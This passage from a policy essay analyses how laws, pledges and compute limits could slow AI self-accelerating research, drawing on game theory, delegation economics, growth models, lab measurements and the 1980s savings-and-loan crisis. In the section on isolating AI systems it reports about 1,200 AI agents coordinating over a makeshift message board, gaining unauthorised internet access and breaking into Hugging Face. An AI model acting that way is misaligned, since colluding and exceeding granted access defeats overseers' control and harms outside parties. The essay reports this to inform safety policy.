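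The model is very simple, with teams that choose once, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and no government. It shows how race pressure could produce more risk than anyone wants, but not how strong that pressure is in practice.

### Two countries and a pledge

A smaller game is enough to compare different kinds of commitment. Two countries each decide whether to slow AI self-acceleration or race. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

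| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing either way, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

If A pledges unconditionally to slow and keeps the pledge, B still gets 4 by racing, so B races and A gets 0. The pledge leaves A worse off than if it had promised nothing, and it doesn't prevent the race.

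A conditional pledge works better. Country A promises to slow if country B slows and to race otherwise, and B promises the same. If each can check what the other is doing, both slow and get 3. Neither gains by backing out, since the other would then race too and both would get 1. Making the offer is also safe, because a country whose offer is refused gets 1, the same as if it had made no offer.

All this depends on verification. Suppose a country that secretly races gets caught in time with probability p, in which case the other races too and the payoff falls to 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, which is no better than honesty once p reaches one third. That threshold is low, but it rises with the prize. If a successful cheat gained a decisive lead worth 10, inspectors would have to catch 78% of cheats. AI self-acceleration might well offer a prize that large, and research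 inside a data centre is presumably harder to observe than a missile silo.

The payoff for racing alone may also be too high. If it were only 2, because uncontrolled acceleration would endanger the winner too, each country would prefer to slow as long as the other did. If B believed A's unconditional pledge to slow, B would then slow too. So whether rivals exploit a country that slows first depends on how dangerous they think self-acceleration is. A government can influence their view by sharing evidence, even without a treaty.

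### Rules under the same pressure

A government under race pressure may also repeal, waive or redefine a rule that requires it to slow. The table shows its incentives to do so, and a rule therefore differs from discretion only to the extent that breaking it would harm the government.

Suppose repealing the law would lower the government's payoff by 0.5 through lost trust. If the rival races, the government gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from repeal and 0 from keeping the law. If the rival slows, the government gets 3.5 from repeal and 3 from keeping the law. The government repeals the law in both cases, so the law does not bind it.

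If breaking the law lowers the government's payoff by 1.5, the government keeps the law in both cases, but it gets a payoff of 0 when the rival races. An unconditional rule strong enough to survive race pressure therefore also lets the rival exploit the government.

A conditional rule avoids this. If the rival races, the law requires nothing and the country gets a payoff of 1. If the rival slows, the government keeps the law because doing so yields 3, while breaking it yields 2.5. So a law that addresses race pressure needs both a condition about rivals and a real penalty for breaking it.

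Adding an enforcer may not create that cost. Mihov and Sibert cite an objection, which they credit to McCallum and others, that a government enforcing a central bank's target just takes over the bank's problem, because it is equally tempted to let the bank inflate. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, traces the cost to audiences. Governments can abolish by decree the institutions they create by decree, so an institution constrains a government only if somebody will notice and punish a breach. Lohmann compares a promise of marriage made in a restaurant with one made in church in front of the relatives.

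Voters can remove a government, but they follow only simple commitments and seldom listen to excuses. There are too few specialists, who can tell a justified exception from a broken promise, to do a government much harm. On this account, a 60-day wait before each new model would be easier to defend against repeal than a threshold for the share of research that AI performs, because voters could see when the government broke it. Repetition also makes a commitment easier to sustain. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), a principal who deals with a long series of agents can sustain a threshold on what they may decide, because the principal has future dealings to protect. A wait before every model creates such a series, while the take-off of AI research may happen only once.

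### Setting a minimum

One kind of partial commitment limits the responses officials may choose and lets them decide within those limits. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies this arrangement, in which a principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and a better-informed agent with different preferences picks one. The paper finds that the best set is an unbroken interval when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

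Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar result for a person who wants to save. The person knows they will be tempted to spend, but also expects to learn things that should affect the decision, such as how badly they need the money this year. Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. For many plausible distributions of needs, this minimum is the only restriction, and the person chooses freely above it. The minimum rises as temptation gets stronger.

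The reasoning is that the person will sometimes want to spend more than any genuine need could justify, so forbidding those choices loses nothing of value. Forbidding officials to respond to a trigger by doing nothing may also lose nothing of value, if no honest reading of the evidence would support inaction.

A worked example shows how much a required minimum can help. The ideal strength of response is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Officials learn the ideal exactly but choose a response b below it, or 0 if the ideal is less than b. Loss is again the square of the error. The legislature can fix the response at 5, leave officials complete discretion, or require a response of at least b.

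| Drift (b) | Fixed response of 5 | Full discretion | Minimum of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 3.47 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 8.33 | 7.20 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 11.73 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 16.67 | 8.33 |

If the drift is 2, officials would choose less than 2 whenever the ideal response is below 4, but the minimum raises their response to 2. In those cases the ideal ranges from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so a response of 2 is right on average. When the ideal is above 4, officials choose as they did before and fall short of it by 2.

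With a drift of 2, discretion is much better than a fixed response, and the minimum improves on discretion only slightly. With a drift of 4, discretion is worse than a fixed response, and the minimum is better than both. With a drift of 5, the minimum binds in every case, so it is the same as the fixed response. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) proves the general result for the opposite case, in which an expert wants to go too high and the best rule is a ceiling. Once the expert's bias reaches half the range, the best rule ignores the expert and fixes the response at the midpoint.

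The example favors officials by assuming they know the ideal response exactly. The legislature knows only the range of the ideal response, but it needs only a rough estimate of how far officials will drift to set a good minimum. If the drift is 2, any minimum up to about 3.5 is better than full discretion, while a minimum of 4 is too high, with a loss of 4.00.

But the result depends on the kind of drift. If officials always did half of what was needed, their expected loss would be 8.33, and no minimum from 0 to 5 would change it. A minimum would strengthen some weak responses, but it would also force officials to overreact when the ideal response was close to zero, and the two effects would cancel exactly. A low minimum would not prevent the worst failures, which would come when a strong response was needed. Race pressure could easily produce this pattern, since a long slowdown helps rivals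 more than a short one. A minimum helps more if the obstacle is the political difficulty of doing anything at all.

*Random Cap* (2026) describes constant bias as the more restrictive of its two main assumptions (the other is squared loss) and warns that other kinds of bias may call for both upper and lower limits, possibly chosen at random. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) analyses a designer who cannot assign any probabilities to the right action, which is closer to the situation with self-acceleration. Limits on the agent's choice are still useful there, though the best ones can again be random. A legislature is unlikely to set the strength of an AI law at random, so these results mainly show that limits can be valuable even to someone who cannot say which response is likely to be right.

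### Overrides that cost something

A minimum does the most damage in a false alarm, when the right response is to do nothing. With a drift of 2, a minimum of 2 reduces the loss by 0.53 on average when the alarm is real. In a false alarm it raises the loss by 4, assuming officials would otherwise have correctly done nothing. So the minimum is worth having only if fewer than about 12% of alarms are false. With a drift of 4 and a minimum of 4, the limit is about 21%. Early measures of AI self-acceleration could well produce a larger share of false alarms than that.

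The obvious fix is to let officials lift the minimum. If they lose nothing by lifting it, they will do so whenever they want a weaker response, which gives them full discretion again. They will lift it only when they care enough if doing so means losing something.

This example keeps the drift and the minimum at 2 and measures officials' unhappiness with a response as the square of its distance from the one they want. In a false alarm, where the ideal response is 0, they want −2, which would mean speeding AI research up. The law doesn't allow that, but lifting the minimum lets them go down to 0, which reduces their unhappiness by 12, from 16 to 4. Lifting the minimum reduces it by 8 when the ideal response is 1, and by 4 when the ideal is 2.

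If lifting the minimum carries an embarrassment penalty of 8 for officials, they do it only when the ideal response is below 1. These are exactly the cases in which they should, because doing nothing is then closer to the ideal than a response of 2. The minimum saves 0.73 on average compared with full discretion. If the penalty is 3, they lift the minimum whenever the ideal is below about 2.3, which is too often, and the average saving falls to 0.43. If the penalty is 13, they never lift it, even in an obvious false alarm. A penalty of the right size therefore leads biased officials to lift the minimum only when they should, even though nobody else can observe the ideal response.

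Embarrassment may do little harm to anyone but the person embarrassed, but some deterrents, such as a month of unnecessary hearings, are pure waste. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, correct Amador and colleagues on this point by showing that waste can be part of the best arrangement even in a very simple case. A wasteful procedure may be worth having if it deters enough unjustified exceptions.

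Lohmann applied the idea to central banks in 1992. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override the banker at a political cost. In ordinary times that cost deters the government from overriding. When a large shock arrives, the government would be willing to bear it, so the banker gives way just far enough to avoid an override. Policy therefore adjusts to large shocks, when flexibility matters most, without the government ever using its power. An agency that enforced an AI rule might likewise soften the rule in hard cases before a minister intervened. The public would then see few overrides and might wrongly conclude that the override power had no effect.

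Mihov and Sibert doubt that governments can do this well. Lohmann's strongest results assume that a government can choose both the banker's preferences and the exact cost of an override. People must also believe that the government would intervene in a crisis but not at other times. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and Mihov and Sibert point out that people are unlikely to agree on what those are. An opportunistic government could invoke the clause in much milder conditions. A law that let ministers waive an AI rule for reasons of national security would have the same problem, because race pressure can nearly always be described as a national security concern.

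### A holding action for AI

A law could combine these ideas in a holding action. Once AI did half of a company's research, the company would automatically have to stop using its newest model for research. A named minister could lift the hold at any time by publishing a signed decision with reasons. Otherwise, it would lapse after 60 days, whether or not the government had chosen a lasting remedy.

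To pass this law, the legislature needs to believe that the hold would slow the acceleration and that the country could undo the hold without unacceptable losses. These are still beliefs about a remedy, but they require much less knowledge than prescribing a permanent cap would.

The automatic start addresses procrastination. Officials who put off unpleasant decisions would delay ordering a slowdown. Under this law, the unpleasant decision is signing an order to lift the hold, so the same habit favours caution. Requiring a signature also deters officials from overriding the hold. If the law let a minister lift the hold on evidence that foreign rivals were not slowing, the hold would become a conditional pledge.

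The main benefit of a hold is time to learn. In the earlier example, a month of study lowered the expected loss by 0.9, but officials had to act at once because progress was so fast that each month of delay added 1.5. Suppose a hold reduces the loss from delay to 0.5 a month but adds 0.2 a month in lost research. Each month of study then adds 0.7 to the loss and removes 0.9, so two months bring a net gain of 0.4. There would be no gain if the hold barely slowed the research or if officials spent the two months arguing.

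The lapse date is the weakest part of the design. If officials have done nothing by day 60, the hold ends with no remedy in place, and inaction drift returns in full. A hold with no end date would prevent this, but it would make the temporary step a permanent rule that nobody had judged to be right. A compromise is to require a recorded vote on a lasting remedy before the hold ends. That ensures a decision, though possibly a bad one, and the legislators who make it will face the same rivals as before.

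### Objections to holding actions

Temporary measures often outlive their purpose. A lapse date prevents this when the cause is neglect, but a legislature can keep renewing a measure, and some people will want it to. Companies behind the frontier would benefit from a hold that let them catch up, and an agency that had hired staff to run it would have reasons to find it necessary. The worry that officials will never start a slowdown is compatible with the worry that they will never end one, because the people who benefit from a hold organise only after it exists. The law could allow a single renewal and require new legislation for anything longer, which would make a hold harder to prolong, though still possible.

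Companies would also try to avoid the trigger. Kydland and Prescott's general lesson is that people adapt to a rule once they know it, and a company facing a hold at 50% would have good reason to report 49%. If it got there by keeping people in charge of more of its research, the law would be working. But if it counted a researcher's glance at the results as human leadership, or moved experiments to an affiliate, the acceleration would continue and the measurements would become less reliable just when officials needed them. A company might also rush to finish as much automated research as possible before reaching the threshold.

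Lawmakers could respond by using several measures, auditing them without notice, and letting officials start a hold even when the formal trigger hasn't been met. The power to start such a hold relies on discretion, so it would be subject to drift, but it would be needed only for companies that evade the measures. Avoidance is also a problem for discretion, because officials who act on reported figures can be misled by them whether or not a law names a threshold.

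False alarms are the most serious of these difficulties, because genuine self-acceleration may be rare in any given period. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it begins in a given quarter, and that a test detects 90% of real cases but gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet quarters. Only about 27% of the test's alarms would then be real. After two or three pointless holds, voters and legislators might support repeal, and the law could be gone by the time a real case arrived.

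Requiring two tests to agree would sharply raise the share of alarms that are real, to about 87%, if the tests' errors were independent. The share of real cases detected would fall from 90% to 81%. But two tests that both use the companies' own data would tend to fail together, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

A short, less disruptive hold also uses up less trust than a more disruptive one, especially if the minister lifts it quickly and explains why. Lohmann uses the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle* for a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. Her main example is Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which regularly missed its published monetary targets. Each time, it explained the miss to specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. A minister who lifted a hold after a false alarm would need a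 similar audience, but many of the people who know enough about AI research to judge the explanation work for the companies.

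## Measurements and growth models: what is known about slowing AI self-acceleration

Whether a hold, a cap or a pause would slow AI self-acceleration depends on what already limits AI research. If companies are short of computing power for experiments, reducing it should slow them a good deal. If they have plenty and mainly lack researchers, the same reduction might hardly matter, and a limit on AI labour would do more. Economists and AI researchers have tried to find out which is the case.

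### The feedback loop and its frictions

The loop could be powerful because a company could run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error in the token count. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

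Better software would then enlarge this workforce without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by the same factor.

Tasks that AI can't do could slow AI self-acceleration a lot, even if there are few of them. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research would go at most ten times faster, even if AI finished the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still produce explosive growth, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard for AI.

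Training time also slows AI self-acceleration, since a large run can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach would reduce the delay.

Data may constrain AI research less than research in other fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. But models can also learn from their own attempts if something can quickly check whether each attempt succeeded. A computer can often do this for a change to AI software, while a biologist may have to wait for a laboratory result.

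### Returns to research effort

Researchers have studied diminishing returns more than the other frictions. In the standard model, adding 1% more researchers makes software quality, A, grow λ% faster. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, so when A is 1% higher, the same research effort makes it grow β% more slowly.

Once AI does all the research, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows.

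Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 paper called *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying numbers, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and work out how fast progress would accelerate:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
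- The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, which is the recent pace for training efficiency.
- Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A modest change in r greatly changes how long the doublings take. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take more than six years.

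The model can't be right indefinitely. With the higher figures, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would become infinite within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The estimates of r are also weak over shorter periods. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made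 after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a newer, lower estimate. It separates research that makes AI cheaper to run from research that makes it more capable, and finds that an intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in about 49% of simulations that allow for these uncertainties. On this evidence, a legislator could predict little better than chance whether fully automated research would lead to an explosion.

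### Is computing power the bottleneck?

All these estimates of r leave out computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power stays the same, research effort rises about 30-fold when σ = 2 but less than doubles when σ = 0.5.

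In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If σ is above 1, software alone could drive an explosion, provided the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, this can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

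Two estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, gave 2.58 and −0.10. The first means that companies can easily replace computing power with labour, and the second that they can hardly do so at all. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates make different assumptions about what the companies buy. The first assumes they buy raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace staff. The second assumes they buy experiments close in size to their largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

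Both versions use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because figures for research computing were so scarce, Whitfill and Wu applied a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one unit of spending on research for every three on training, to every company and year. This could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

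Chan and colleagues leave open how much small experiments can show about what works in a very large model. Researchers may learn little from such experiments, though they can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Current measurements could help if they showed what was driving progress. METR made the most detailed ones during eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

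*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7. A law that took effect when progress reached twice its earlier rate could therefore have been triggered or not, depending on the method of analysis.

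Anthropic wrote in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that document.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this reasoning well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

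Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this extra computing power accounts for much of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because companies also use computing power to run experiments.

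The acceleration may also have a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic went through the same change a year later. If so, each company had a single jump to a faster but steady rate of improvement, which can be explained without a feedback loop.

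Researchers' productivity seems to have risen by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates a labour speedup of about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

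Staff at Anthropic informally put the figure at about 12. If they are right, a very large increase in labour has only doubled progress, so limited computing power or diminishing returns must already be slowing the company. Cotra's calculation isn't separate evidence, because it assumes both.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts instead from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, which by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its earlier level. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa infers that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not quality.

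The evidence for acceleration at OpenAI comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

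gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary causes could explain this striking change. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at almost the same time.

Broader measures of OpenAI's capabilities show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs. A model can also improve greatly without any change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

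The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI may all be correct, since they track different things. The recent speed-up they describe could still be explained by AI labour, more computing power for experiments, or one-off improvements in method. A remedy that works for one of these causes may do little if the speed-up has a different cause.

### The candidate remedies

| Remedy | When it would slow research most | How companies could get around it | Main cost |
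|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for experiments | Experiments are the bottleneck | More AI labour, smaller experiments | Safety researchers lose experiments too |
| Cap on AI labour | AI labour is driving the speed-up | More capable models within the same cap | Lost productivity, including in safety work |
| Limit on capability gains per period | Under any friction, if the measure is good | Gains that the measure misses | Delays to useful abilities |
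| Pause on particular workloads | Long training runs set the pace | Similar work under another label or elsewhere | Interrupted runs and idle chips |
| Human approval | Reviews take real time | Hasty reviews, or many changes in one request | Staff time and delay |
| Isolation of AI systems | Research relies on outside tools or data | People carrying results in and out | Slower, less convenient work |

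**Capping computing power for experiments.** Greenblatt's formula implies, roughly, that halving the computing power for experiments would reduce software progress by 27%, and that a company could make up the loss with 76% more labour. A 90% cut would reduce progress by about 65%, and the company would need 6.6 times the labour to make up for it. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, extra labour would hardly help, and even a small cut would slow research roughly in proportion. If their first estimate is right, companies could make up the loss more easily than the formula implies.

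Chips are easier to count than ideas, but a cap on chips alone misses efficiency gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers these gains a very large part of the acceleration.

**Capping AI labour** acts directly on the feedback loop, but its effect depends on the form of the cap. In the full-automation model, permanently halving the computing power that runs AI researchers would lengthen the 17 months to about 45. The acceleration would still happen, because better software would let the remaining chips do more and more research.

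Fixing the effective amount of AI labour would end the acceleration, whatever the value of r, as long as ideas kept getting harder to find. With β close to 1, successive doublings of software quality would then take about 4.5, 9 and 18 months. To keep effective labour fixed, officials would have to halve the permitted computing power every time efficiency doubled, and they would need a trustworthy measure of efficiency. They would also have to decide when an AI system that helps a researcher write code counts as a researcher.

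Officials could limit capability gains without knowing which friction matters, because the limit applies to the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a version based partly on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a commitment by companies not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached particular milestones.

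It is hard to find a measure that keeps working once companies have a reason to get around it. Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit was in place and use them as soon as it rose. A mixture of measures would be harder to evade, though benchmarks become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Amodei's waiting period between models avoids the need to measure capability but doesn't limit how much capability can increase from one model to the next.

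Pausing particular workloads would be most effective if long training runs limit how fast AI improves, because a company couldn't make up the lost weeks by adding researchers. Officials would need to know which computers were doing which work, and a company could continue similar work elsewhere. Chan and colleagues' warning about a government slowing everyone except a favoured developer applies most directly to this remedy, because choosing which workloads to stop gives officials a great deal of power over individual companies.

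Requiring human approval by law creates a task that AI can't do. If careful reviews took 5% of the time that the research used to take, progress could never exceed 20 times its old speed, no matter how good AI became. But a person who approved hundreds of changes after a glance wouldn't slow progress. Chan and colleagues worry that people who do less of the research will lose the expertise they need to spot problems, in which case even a slow review might catch little.

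Isolating AI systems from outside networks mainly makes acceleration safer. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disconnected networks would make this harder. They would slow research only as far as it depends on outside tools or data, and a company could develop dangerous models on an isolated network fairly quickly.

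### What would work under every explanation

AI research can't continue without computing power, so the remedy for AI self-acceleration is partly known. A sufficiently deep cut in research computing at every leading company would slow the acceleration, whatever was driving it.

Such a cut would have to cover both experiments and the AI systems that do the research. Whitfill and Wu's model has constant returns to scale, so once AI does nearly all the work, halving both inputs halves research effort whether σ is 2.58 or zero. (In the version that replaces raw computing power with large experiments, this holds only if the company also keeps training models of the same size.) If only one input is capped, the company can substitute the other, and the two estimates differ on how easily it can do so.

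It is much less certain how mild a limit on computing power could be and still slow self-acceleration. A freeze at today's level might be enough if large experiments are the bottleneck. But the calculation that produced a tenfold speed-up in 17 months already assumes a roughly constant stock of computing power. If that calculation is right, a freeze would not prevent the speed-up, and the limit would have to keep getting tighter.

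If the recent speed-up came from one-off improvements, no remedy may be needed yet. A deep cut would still slow research and prevent a lot of useful work, and officials might credit it with stopping an acceleration that would not have continued anyway.

For limits on computing power, at least, the uncertainty is mostly about strength and side effects. That weakens the claim that a legislature could only guess at a remedy, but it doesn't settle what limit to set. The growth models also describe a company or the whole field and include no competitor outside the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. A cut in computing power that worked perfectly on the companies it covered could still fail if enough research moved to others.

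Several missing facts would narrow the choice of remedy. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With a few years of those figures from several companies, economists could estimate σ without assuming that every company spends like OpenAI did in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it.

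Experiments would be even better. A company could give some randomly chosen teams half their usual computing power for a month, restrict AI assistance for others, and compare what they achieved. This would show which shortage reduced their output more, though a month is too short to show how a whole company would adapt.

Some of the missing evidence exists but has not been made public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, along with estimates of algorithmic progress. This is close to the information a legislator would need to choose between capping experiments and capping AI labour. A government with the power to demand it could learn a good deal before any trigger was met, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal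 that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

None of this evidence would show when it is safe to lift a limit. Monitoring might help officials judge, but Chan and colleagues say that reliably using AI to oversee AI is an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. The growth models have no variable for safety, so researchers can use them to estimate how many months a limit would gain but not how many months safety research needs.

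## The record of triggers and discretion in banking and epidemics

A well-chosen limit on computing power would help only if officials used it in time. Bank supervisors and health officials have long had to act early against dangers they couldn't measure well, sometimes under written triggers and sometimes at their own discretion. Their record is some guide to how officials behave.

### Insolvent thrifts in the 1980s

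American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When short-term interest rates rose above 16% in 1981, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

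Supervisors already had a trigger of sorts, because thrifts had to hold a minimum amount of capital. Capital is what the owners would have left if a firm sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer bear any. As the losses grew, the supervisors lowered the minimum from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. They also relaxed the accounting rules so that a healthy thrift that took over an insolvent one could write off the shortfall over as long as 40 years, instead of ten. This precedent supports the worry that governments will redefine an AI trigger just before it is met.

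Supervisors knew the remedy for an insolvent thrift, which was to close it, sell it or make its owners put in more money. But closing all the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and the thrifts' insurance fund held $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and didn't want to alarm people with a wave of closures. Many officials also thought the losses would disappear once interest rates fell.

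Interest rates did fall, but by then many thrifts were losing money for other reasons. The owners of an insolvent thrift have little left to lose, so they are drawn to risky investments that might recover their losses, and the insurer bears most of the loss if those investments fail. Congress had also given thrifts new powers to lend for property development. Their assets grew by 56% in three years, and property prices then fell. The final cost was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

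Waiting may not have multiplied the cost by six, because the $25 billion figure assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their assets by 10%. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) reports that the economist Edward Kane put the cost at $100 billion as early as 1982. If Kane was right, most of the money had already been lost, although lower interest rates would later have recovered some of it.

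Studies of individual thrifts give a better idea of what the delay cost. Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office examined 1,130 thrifts that had failed or were about to, and estimated that closing each one as soon as it became insolvent would have saved $66 billion in 1990 dollars. Kane and Yu (1994) point out in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* that his sample leaves out the thrifts that recovered, for which waiting was the better choice.

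DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided this bias by starting with 952 thrifts that had failed to meet capital standards at the end of 1979, including those that later recovered. They found that delay cost more than twice as much as prompt action would have. Kane and Yu put the difference at $6 billion to $12 billion. However, George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded from 1985 to 1989 data that waiting had paid off for taxpayers. Kane and Yu found from the same data that the cost of delay rose on average, though not every year.

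Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, 68 were solvent again by the end of 1987, although some of these had recovered by raising outside capital, which a strict policy would have required anyway. Supervisors who waited were therefore right about a sizeable minority of thrifts, but they still seem to have lost money overall.

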